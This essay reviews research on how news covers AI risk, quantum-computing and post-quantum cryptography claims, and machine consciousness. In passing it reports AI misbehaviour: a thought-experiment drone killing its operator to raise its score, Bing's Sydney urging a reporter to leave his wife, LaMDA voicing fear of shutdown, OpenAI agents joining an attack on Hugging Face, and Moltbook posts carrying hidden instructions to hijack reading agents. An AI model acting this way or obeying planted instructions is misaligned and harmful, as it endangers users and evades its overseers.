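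Magalhães argues that this serves big technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. The first point is plausible, since voters are unlikely to demand a halt to something they think nobody can stop. But comparing AI to nuclear weapons could have the opposite effect, because governments restrict those weapons very tightly. Calling AI "inevitable" is an exaggeration only if governments could stop or greatly slow it, which is a political question that studying news coverage can't answer.

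### Doom

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes a press "flooded with doomsday scenarios" in 2023, when *TIME* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover. The article blames the commercial appeal of bad news, and faults reporters for not saying that the warnings come from two overlapping movements. Effective altruism tries to work out how money and effort can do the most good, and the rationality movement, which grew up around the online forum LessWrong, tries to improve people's reasoning. Both have rich backers who fund work on existential risk. Readers should know who pays for a warning, just as they should know that an executive praising a product owns shares in it, but neither fact shows whether the claim is exaggerated.

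Freethink says dystopian stories outweighed utopian ones, citing an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. This is decent evidence that the headlines weren't promotional, but much weaker evidence that they were dystopian, since the other 87% could include neutral headlines and worries about students cheating.

Studies that separate the kinds of AI risk find much less coverage of extinction than complaints about sensational reporting suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers news from 27 countries, found that societal risks were the most prominent, followed by legal and rights-related risks, risks to people's thinking, and unsafe content. Existential risks came fifth out of six, ahead of environmental ones, and were "a small but not entirely insignificant part" of the reporting. Vicsek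 and colleagues found that only a few of the 208 US newspaper articles they studied mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, although their sample ended before ChatGPT's release.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, examine coverage between January 2022 and October 2024 in more detail. They searched a global news database for 40 AI-related terms and managed to download 31,252 articles from outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They then used the language model GPT-4o to pick out articles that described effects of AI, summarise the negative effects and sort these into seven categories. Its sorting closely matched the researchers' own on a sample of 300.

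The researchers used the model to identify negative effects in 12,385 articles, about 40% of those downloaded. That share may overstate how negative ordinary AI news is, because nine of their search terms came from a database of AI failures. They also could not download articles behind paywalls, so the sample overrepresents free news sites, the opposite bias to that of the studies of elite newspapers.

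Articles that described negative effects of AI most often covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, such as inequality, and deliberate misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 45% of the South African articles, 37% of the American ones and 25% of the Israeli ones. The share covering misuse ranged from 31% in the United States to 39% in Australia. An article could count in more than one category.

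The category "AI system safety, failures and limitations" appeared in 20% of the American articles. It includes extinction, but also chatbots with weak safeguards and software that doesn't work, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how many articles were about extinction.

Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Misuse appeared in 43% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36% of those from left-wing outlets. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36% and 25%, respectively. The two sides often meant different things by these dangers. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-wing outlets reported the arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software wrongly matched her to a carjacking suspect.

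The examples of AI safety coverage from left-wing outlets were about unreliable systems, while those from right-wing outlets included warnings about human extinction. These examples don't establish how often either side wrote about extinction, but a reader's idea of "AI risk" may depend a good deal on which website they visit.

American news coverage of AI may sound alarmed partly because American coverage of most topics does. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Their sample, from January 2022 to September 2024, contained 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 from the same search that were mainly about something else. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged each article's sentiment and wrote a one-sentence moral, the lesson a reader would take away.

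North American articles about AI were 15 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral. They were also more often negative, at 33% compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But North American articles were less often negative about AI than about other subjects, where 41% were negative.

When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same sentiment, the 15-point gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5 points. They take this as a sign that much of the caution comes from the news being negative in general. The adjustment is hard to interpret, though, because a warning is usually negative. If a newspaper prints more warnings about AI because it has found more problems, adjusting for negativity hides most of the difference. The comparison with other subjects is better evidence for their view.

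More cheerful news coverage elsewhere does not mean that North American coverage is too cautious. Chinese media work under state control, and the Chinese government wants a strong AI industry.

All these studies count articles, but distortion depends on what people read. Freethink quotes a *Guardian* journalist who said the paper's article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as its companion on best cases. Suppose 5 of every 100 AI stories are about doom and each attracts five times as many readers as an ordinary story. Doom would then account for 25 of every 120 readings, or about 21%. This is only an illustration, since the *Guardian* figure compares just two articles, but it shows how critics could be right to remember a lot of doom even if researchers are right that few articles are about it.

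### The claim that AI had stalled

Coverage can also distort belief by understating AI's abilities or dangers. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, makes this complaint in a September 2025 blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. The post compares commentary on AI with the early weeks of Covid-19, when journalists and politicians treated a pandemic as a remote possibility although the trend in cases already pointed to one. Schrittwieser argues that people likewise see today's AI make mistakes and conclude that it will never do the job well. Anthropic benefits if people expect rapid progress, but the complaint is easy to test.

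A month earlier, *The New Yorker* had published Cal Newport's *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. Newport took this as a sign that building ever larger models no longer produced large improvements, and described a future of gradual progress.

That forecast held up poorly. Less than a year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. By the autumn of 2026, the people arguing about the AP Stylebook could cite AI systems that had solved famous mathematical problems.

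A sensible forecast can turn out wrong, so it is fairer to judge Newport's by the evidence available in August 2025, which gave good reasons to doubt it. METR had reported in March that the length of the software tasks AI agents could complete was doubling about every seven months, and GPT-5 roughly kept to that trend. In July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had achieved gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. GPT-5 did fall short of many people's hopes, as Newport said, but it was a mistake to infer from this that progress was slowing.

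Some commentators were still playing AI down in 2026. In May, Michael Davis (2026), a research fellow in law at the University of Technology Sydney, asked whether "superintelligence" meant anything more than doing some things very fast, such as answering prompts with "statistically probable answers". Davis has a point that "intelligence" is vague and that this helps people sell things. But "statistically probable" describes how a language model chooses its words. It doesn't limit what the model can do with them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face two months later also ran on language models.

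An essay and an opinion piece can't establish how common such understatement is, and none of the samples described here extends to the summer of 2025. The best systematic evidence comes from an earlier lull. Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles in leading newspapers from a period that ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, just before the boom. Over half mentioned AI's shortcomings, and only five mentioned fears of massive job losses. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and when they did, someone was usually criticising them as unrealistic. Some articles predicted small steps, and a few welcomed the slow progress because it would preserve jobs.

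Much of this coverage was accurate. The *New York Times* correctly reported that IBM's Watson, once promoted as a revolution in medicine, had failed to live up to the company's grand visions. But 90% of the articles focused mainly on the present. Vicsek and colleagues argue that such reporting can lead readers to assume that the future will look much the same, though they did not test this on readers. There were already signs that the future would look different. Sanguinetti notes that image generators such as DALL-E 2 had set off a sharp rise in AI coverage in the months before ChatGPT appeared.

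### Tone and truth

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Vicsek and colleagues counted only grandiose optimism as hype, so predictions of catastrophe would not have counted. An article's headline, text and pictures can also give different impressions. Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from AI articles in six German print outlets for *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* and found that people appeared more prominently than robots, despite the common complaint about science-fiction pictures.

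The answer also depends on when the coverage was published. Sanguinetti cites two studies that found about six times as many AI articles in the six months after ChatGPT's release as in the six months before. Some studies of tone after the release found alarm, while others found a turn towards explanation and expert sources.

Automated coding adds some uncertainty. The two language models that Piper and Pearman used often chose different keywords for the articles' morals, though human readers found most of both models' keywords at least moderately relevant.

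Coding the tone of news coverage, even perfectly, would not show whether the coverage exaggerates. A coder would correctly mark "Chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 3 of 10 tests" as negative, and the headline is accurate if that was the result. The coder would also be correct to mark "New AI will end cancer within five years" as positive, though nobody has evidence for it.

Sanguinetti describes much AI coverage as sensationalist, superficial and speculative, and worries about how far it departs from the real systems. Measuring this would require knowing what the systems could do when each story appeared. The review's suggestions for future research include studying other kinds of media, the causes of slanted coverage in newsrooms and its effects on the public, but they don't include checking whether the stories are true.

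Researchers could study exaggeration in AI news as others have studied health press releases, by comparing each news story with the research it describes. They could check whether a story leaves out the conditions of a test or reports a company's prediction as fact. They could also compare past forecasts with what happened. About 85 of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues collected compare AI's present with its future, mostly predicting improvement, and enough time has passed to check many of those predictions.

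## How is quantum computing misreported, and what follows for policy?

News stories about quantum computing are easy to compare with the research behind them, because the field's boldest claims usually come with a published paper.

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and a group of qubits can be in a combination of all the strings that the same number of bits could store. Journalists often conclude that the machine tries every answer at once, but measuring the qubits produces only one string, partly at random. A useful program must therefore first make the wrong answers cancel out, as waves do when they meet out of step. Researchers know how to do this for only some kinds of problem, including simulating molecules and finding the prime factors of a huge number. Finding those factors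 would break RSA, an encryption method that much of the internet uses. For most everyday work, a quantum computer would be no better than a laptop. Today's machines are also too small and error-prone to threaten banking or messaging, according to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

### Four claims and their corrections

In November 2022 *Nature* published an experiment on nine qubits of a Google processor. Some physicists think that the equations for certain quantum systems also describe a wormhole, a tunnel between two regions of space. The researchers shrank one such system to fit on the chip, then passed information through it. Quanta Magazine's headline was "Physicists Create a Wormhole Using a Quantum Computer", although the experiment was a simulation and opened no tunnel through space. Quanta later changed the headline to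 "a Holographic Wormhole", which is more accurate but probably helped few readers who didn't already know the theory. In 2023 the physicists Bryce Kobrin, Thomas Schuster and Norman Yao argued that the shrunken system had lost the features that made the original resemble a wormhole, but the experimenters disagreed.

In October 2024, news outlets ran headlines claiming that Chinese researchers had broken "military-grade" encryption with a quantum computer. The researchers, at Shanghai University, used a quantum annealer, a machine designed for optimisation problems, to factor a 22-bit number, which is below 4.2 million. A phone can factor a product of two primes that size by trying at most 309 candidates for the smaller prime. RSA keys typically have 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits. "Military-grade" usually refers to a different method, AES-256, which the researchers did not break. The security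 expert Bruce Schneier rejected the story that month in a blog post, *No, the Chinese Have Not Broken Modern Encryption Systems* (2024).

Google announced its Willow chip in December 2024. The main advance was in error correction, which spreads one piece of information over many qubits so that the machine can catch errors. Adding qubits had usually added errors too, but on Willow each step up in size roughly halved the error rate. Google's blog post also reported that Willow took under five minutes to finish a test calculation that would take a leading supercomputer 10 septillion years, and said this speed "lends credence to the notion" that quantum computers work in parallel universes. TechCrunch's headline was "Google says its new quantum chip indicates that multiple universes exist". Some physicists think that quantum mechanics describes many universes, but the main rival interpretations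 predict the same result for Willow, so its speed isn't evidence for one over another.

Microsoft unveiled Majorana 1 in February 2025 and called it the first processor to run on topological qubits, which would store information in an exotic state of matter that resists errors. The BBC's headline was "Powerful quantum computers in years not decades, says Microsoft". But the accompanying *Nature* paper described a way of measuring a device, and the journal's editors noted in the peer-review file that the results "do not represent evidence" for the exotic state. Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, argued that Microsoft's test for that state could give false positives. Microsoft stood by its claim and presented more data a month later. The new data left several physicists unconvinced, though the chip may still prove to be what Microsoft announced.

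The claims about parallel universes and "years not decades" came from the companies, not from reporters, much as exaggeration in health news often comes from the press release. TechCrunch and the BBC attributed the claims correctly. But attributing a claim to Google protects the reporter more than the reader, who may not know that other physicists think Google is wrong.

### The lattice results of November 2026

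News about encryption can change people's plans, which a wormhole headline is unlikely to do. Governments and companies are replacing methods such as RSA with post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should withstand attacks by quantum ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) published the first three standards in August 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about these grids seem to be very hard even for a quantum computer. Both standards use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make encryption more efficient but might also help an attacker.

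On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on results that an unreleased version of its Claude model found. The main paper proves that a quantum computer could solve some structured-lattice problems much faster than was previously known to be possible, if the lattices are large enough. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Found a Theoretical Crack in Post-Quantum Encryption* that AI models wrote proofs of 132 main theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

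The condition about size is what many headlines lost. A structured lattice consists of blocks of size n. If the number of blocks stays fixed, the running time of the new attack grows roughly as n^(c log n), where c is a constant. Mathematicians call this quasi-polynomial, and for large n it is far smaller than the exponential time of earlier attacks. For small n it can be far larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes n^(20 log₂ n):

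| Block size n | Old attack, steps | New attack, steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁵¹²⁰ |

In this example, the new attack becomes the faster one somewhere between 4,096 and 8,192. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use blocks of size 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more blocks.

Anthropic had shared drafts with the US government and outside cryptographers on 16 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack "falls far short of compromising" the standards. The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even against the standards' weakest versions. The number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.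 Older attacks need far less computation, and even that is far more than anyone can carry out.

The panel still expected researchers to improve the attack soon, but left open whether improvements would ever make it practical. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, use the highest security level they can, and combine methods that rely on different mathematics. Anthropic said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Its other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

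### "Cracked"

Some outlets reported a break anyway. *Anthropic finds weakness in quantum cryptography* (Mark, 2026), a post on a financial blog, added "cracking data encryption" to that headline. The headline also named the wrong field, since quantum cryptography uses quantum physics to protect messages and does not involve lattices. A Guardian story from 30 November has "cracked encryption" in its web address, which often preserves a story's first headline.

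The same thing had happened in July, when Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody yet relied on. The URL of The Hacker News (2026) article contains "cracked post quantum", but the article explains that the attack does not extend to lattice cryptography in general. The attack cut the work needed to break HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million, but the two larger versions remained impractical to attack. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), inferred a danger to Bitcoin, which doesn't use HAWK.

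Specialist outlets did better in November. Otto (2026) followed the headline *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* with "not a reason to worry", and explained that the method is faster only in theory. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) answered "Not yet" when addressing whether the result breaks the standards. Woollacott's (2026) headline, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, was slightly too reassuring, because the panel had left open whether a better version of the attack could threaten the standards.

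### The other discovery

Rumours had circulated for two weeks before Anthropic published its papers. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*, describes how Elon Musk spread a claim, which he had heard from "a few people", that an AI lab could break RSA-2048. Germany's cybersecurity agency had its experts investigate the claim. When the papers turned out to concern lattices, the rumours seemed to have an innocent explanation. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, contrasts the speculation about secretly broken standards with a theoretical result that did not yet endanger anyone.

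A day later, on 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that it was unclear whether the warning referred to Anthropic's papers. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) covered the official warning and then Anthropic's method, which made it easy to assume that the method had prompted the warning.

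On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters that the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not name the affected algorithms. Two days later OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the finding (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic confirm their models found weaknesses in the internet's encryption*). On 7 December the *New York Times* identified the weak point as elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much web browsing, messaging and banking. According to Tangermann's summary, *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (2026), Anthropic had known since at least October, and OpenAI reproduced the result in November.

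This changes how some of the earlier coverage should be judged. On 28 November, The News International's *Are AI labs hiding AI breakthrough that could crack the world's encryption?* (2026) opened with the claim that AI "is no longer a force for good", which no result in cryptography could support. But AI companies were withholding discoveries about encryption in everyday use, so the answer to the headline was closer to yes than to no. The calm stories of 1 December described the lattice papers correctly, but a reader who concluded from them that the rumours were baseless ended up with a less accurate belief than before.

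### What readers make of it

Very little research examines how quantum news affects the public, and much of what exists covers the message rather than its effect on the audience. Aletta Meinsma of Leiden University and colleagues (2023) analysed 501 TEDx talks that mentioned quantum science. Speakers mentioned the benefits of quantum technology more often than its risks. About a quarter of the talks presented quantum science as "spooky" or otherwise mysterious, a description that goes back to Albert Einstein's phrase "spooky action at a distance". Meinsma and colleagues worry that such language persuades people that they can't understand the subject, and so discourages them from having a say in it, but they did not question anyone who had watched the talks.

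The group later ran a survey experiment in which several hundred Dutch adults read differently framed texts about quantum technology. It measured engagement, such as whether people wanted to learn more and how much they felt they knew. People can feel well informed and still be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the texts distorted their beliefs.

Market prices are cruder evidence. Semblen's *NSA urges faster post-quantum encryption upgrade*, a comparison of news coverage, records that Bitcoin fell to near a two-year low on 3 December, after eight technology companies backed the official advice. Euronews put the fall at roughly 12% in a day and Dawn at more than 5%. Investors evidently noticed, but they may not have been misled, since Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break.

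### Did exaggeration change policy?

The decision to replace today's encryption came long before the rumours. In August 2024, NIST was already urging administrators to switch "as soon as possible". In June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. NIST approved its own plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), on 21 October.

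There were good reasons for this unrelated to headlines. Spies can collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have the means, so secrets that must be kept for decades need protection early. The machines required also seem closer than they did. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. In 2025 Gidney estimated that it would take fewer than a million qubits and less than a week.

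The new urgency in December 2026 also had a sound basis. Companies had told the US government about the weaknesses directly, and the NCSC learned of them from its American partner through classified channels. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended, and that the internet company Cloudflare has moved its target from 2029 to 2027. Press attention may have helped persuade other companies, but nobody has measured this. The NSA's guidance left the lattice standards unchanged, so the "cracked" headlines don't seem to have misled the officials who mattered most.

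They could still have misdirected someone running a hospital's computers. The false story about RSA at least encouraged people to adopt the new standards. A story that post-quantum encryption has been cracked discourages them from switching, because the replacement seems to be already broken. The review group warned that delay would prolong the use of older systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily. Ryan thinks that people who panic and rush to replace their lattice-based keys are more likely to expose data by making a mistake than to protect it.

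Repeated false alarms may also have made organisations slower to act. Whitehouse complained that some treat the British deadlines as optional, and rejected the excuse that powerful quantum computers "may never turn up". People who read in 2024 that China had broken modern encryption, and then saw their banks operating as usual, might well have concluded that the whole threat was hype. This is only a guess, since no one has surveyed them.

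## How does coverage of machine consciousness affect what people believe?

There is no agreed test for whether a chatbot has feelings, so neither an engineer who says one does nor the reporter who hears the claim can check it the way cryptographers can check whether a new attack breaks an encryption standard.

A system is conscious if it has experiences, such as pain or the taste of coffee. "Sentient" often means the same thing, though some writers reserve it for the ability to feel good or bad. Whether an AI system is conscious is a separate question from whether it is highly capable or dangerous, but news stories tend to merge the three. A newborn baby is conscious but can do very little, and hardly anyone thinks a chess program is conscious, even though it can beat any human at chess.

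An AI system's danger depends on what it can do, what it has access to and what its training steers it towards. The drone in Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment killed its operator to raise its score, which it could have done without resentment. Consciousness matters morally, because people could wrong a conscious machine. Readers who confuse consciousness with danger may fear a chatbot because it talks about its feelings, or decide that AI is safe because it has no feelings.

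People can distinguish between intelligence and conscious experience when they judge an AI model. In an experiment reported in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), people who thought a model was more intelligent were more willing to take its advice, but people who thought it had more conscious experience were not.

### LaMDA and Sydney

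In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed that the company's conversational system LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine also published a conversation in which LaMDA called itself a person and described a deep fear of being turned off. Google rejected the claim and fired him the following month.

The conversation was weak evidence that LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine had put it together from several sessions, and near the start he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, then asked if that was true. A language model learns to continue a conversation plausibly, and agreeing with him was a plausible way to continue. A year earlier, Google had shown LaMDA answering questions as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

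The *Post*'s headline, "The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life", attributed the belief to Lemoine, but his job made it look like inside knowledge. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* uses the case to show that technical expertise doesn't protect people from mistaking fluent talk about feelings for actual feelings.

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot, code-named Sydney, to its Bing search engine. Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* talked to it for two hours and asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden side of a personality. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be alive, declared its love for Roose and urged him to leave his wife. The newspaper put "I want to be alive" in the headline of the transcript.

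Roose wrote in his article that Sydney was not sentient. He worried instead that such systems might talk people into doing harm. Microsoft had found that long conversations could confuse the model, and it soon limited each one to five exchanges. The episode was good evidence that a large company had released a system it could not reliably control, whether or not the system felt anything.

### Moltbook

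Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, accounts on it were debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and announcing the end of humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning runaway progress in AI.

Much of the spectacle on Moltbook came from people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that anyone could post as any agent through Moltbook's exposed database. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, found that several viral screenshots came from marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

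Li also tried to distinguish posts that agents made on their own from posts that people had prompted. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so Li treated irregular posting as a sign of human involvement. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours scores about 0.1, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours scores well above 1. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 55% scored above 1.

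Li concludes that people drove the viral stories "overwhelmingly", partly because none of six crazes began with a clearly autonomous account. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Li could classify the timing of only four of the six originators. If those four had been picked at random from the accounts Li classified, there would be about a 52% chance (0.85⁴) that none was autonomous. Irregular posting also doesn't prove that a person was involved, since an agent might only sometimes find something to answer.

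A two-day shutdown was supposed to test the method, but Li describes it inconsistently. In one passage, the human-run accounts came back first because a person had to log each agent in again. In another, the autonomous agents resumed before the humans returned. The evidence from Wiz, 404 Media and Stewart doesn't depend on this test.

The corrections also went too far. The headline of Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) said that the viral posts "were human-written, not AI", and the article credited MIT Technology Review. The passage from that magazine quoted in Schneier's *On Moltbook* (2026) says only that people wrote many of the viral comments and set up and prompted the bots that wrote the rest. Stewart told the Associated Press that the posts were probably a mixture and that autonomous agents were "not science fiction" (AP story carried by Fortune, 2026). Readers who decided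 that AI agents only pretend to coordinate were badly prepared for July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Even posts that no human had prompted would have been poor evidence of consciousness, because language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about robots becoming conscious. In another Fortune (2026) article, Batra, one of the researchers behind Facebook's negotiating chatbots, said the training data probably included coverage of that experiment. The false 2017 stories about a secret machine language may therefore have helped produce the secret-language posts of 2026.

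Moltbook did pose real dangers, but they were less dramatic. Li cites an analysis by the Simula Research Laboratory, which found that 2.6% of the content contained hidden instructions meant to hijack any agent that read it. An agent with access to its owner's email could do damage by following those instructions, even if it wasn't conscious.

### How many people think AI is conscious?

Estimates of how many people think AI is conscious depend heavily on how the question is asked. For a paper published in 2024, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents to rate, on a scale up to 100, how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two-thirds chose a rating above the minimum. The University of Waterloo headlined its press release "Is AI conscious? Most people say yes", but that majority would include someone who answered 5 out of 100, which is very nearly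 a no.

*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) has the same problem. It reports that over 90% of respondents thought AI could be conscious in some way, but that figure counts everyone who chose an answer other than "completely unlikely" on a five-point scale (112 of 123 people).

The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to animals and digital minds, asks about this more directly in its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares two samples of US adults from late 2024, one that closely matched the national population and one from Prolific, a website that many researchers use to recruit participants.

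| AIMS, late 2024 | National sample (1,099) | Prolific sample (1,510) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentient AIs already exist: yes | 17% | 11% |
| Sentient AIs already exist: no | 45% | 64% |
| Sentient AIs already exist: not sure | 38% | 25% |
| Sentient AIs are possible: yes | 35% | 41% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

About one American in six believed that sentient AI already existed, far short of a majority. More than twice as many were unsure, which is a reasonable answer given the state of the science.

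AI researchers' views are one possible benchmark for judging whether coverage has distorted public beliefs, though few AI researchers study consciousness. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public. The median researcher put the chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2024 at 1%, and the median member of the public put it at 5%. For 2034 the figures were 25% and 30%, and for 2100 they were 70% and 60%. If coverage has distorted the typical person's estimates, they are still fairly close to the researchers'.

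Even people who think AI has some sentience think it has only a little. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reports that the public usually rates AI as less sentient than ants. In an experiment it describes, participants could earn more money by "harming" an AI in an economic game. When the AI said it was sentient, participants' beliefs changed little, and they tended to treat the claim as pretence.

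That makes a transcript of a chatbot claiming to be alive less likely to convince many readers. But the chatbot's style may persuade readers even when a plain claim doesn't. According to *AI models as consciousness attributors*, an earlier survey found that emotional expression and reflection on its own thinking did more to make a chatbot seem conscious than apparent knowledge did. The same cue could also make some respondents less inclined to see consciousness.

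### News or personal use?

The evidence that news and other stories influence what people believe about AI comes mainly from the first *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), which polled 1,232 US adults in late 2021. How much people read or watched about AI predicted five of six measures of moral concern for AI and seven of nine forecasts about it. Owning an AI or robotic device predicted neither moral concern nor forecasts.

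This comparison is of limited use because the question about exposure combined news with films, comics, product descriptions and academic papers. A devoted *Star Trek* viewer could have scored higher than a daily newspaper reader. The devices included robot vacuum cleaners, which are a poor guide to the effect of chatbots that hold personal conversations. People who already find AI fascinating may also seek out more stories about it.

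Some evidence also links personal use of chatbots to belief in their consciousness. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reported that, in Colombatto and Fleming's survey, the more often people used chatbots, the more consciousness they attributed to them. The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed thousands of people in more than 70 countries and reports that 36.3% had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". That figure combines two different experiences, since someone can feel understood by a chatbot without thinking that it is conscious.

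The 2024 AIMS samples seem to show the opposite. The Prolific participants had talked to AI more and had read and watched more about it, yet fewer of them thought that sentient AI existed. They were also better educated and less religious, so the gap may not be due to chatbots or news.

Changes over time are more informative. LaMDA, ChatGPT and Sydney all received heavy coverage between the 2021 and 2023 surveys. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) found that people reported more exposure to stories about AI, felt more threatened by it, and were more likely to say that current AIs can think analytically and that sentient AI will arrive within a century. But only nine of 93 comparisons showed a statistically significant change. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), a separate survey from summer 2023,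 found that the belief that AIs were already sentient was about as common as in 2021.

People seem to have changed their views of what AI can do but mostly kept their views of what it feels. That is a sensible response to ChatGPT, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that sensational stories had persuaded the public that machines were conscious. With samples of about 1,100, the surveys could still have missed an effect on a small group. They also can't show whether news or personal use matters more, because none of them both measured news separately from fiction and tracked the same people as they took up chatbots.

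### The "pseudoscience" letter

Reporters who want a better source than an enthusiastic engineer can turn to scientists, but scientists disagree about which theories of consciousness deserve serious consideration. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* notes that these theories are multiplying rather than converging.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, equates consciousness with how much a system's parts influence one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. This amount is called phi. Under the theory, only physical wiring matters, so an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even if it perfectly simulated a human brain. The theory also implies that some simple grids of logic gates are conscious, although they do nothing intelligent. Tononi accepts this implication, which many scientists find absurd.

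In June 2023, researchers presented experiments that tested integrated information theory against a rival, and news stories described it as a leading account of consciousness. In September, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called the theory pseudoscience. They objected to the coverage and argued that the experiments had tested predictions with little connection to the theory's central claims. The philosopher David Chalmers and others thought the theory had many problems but that calling it pseudoscience was disproportionate.

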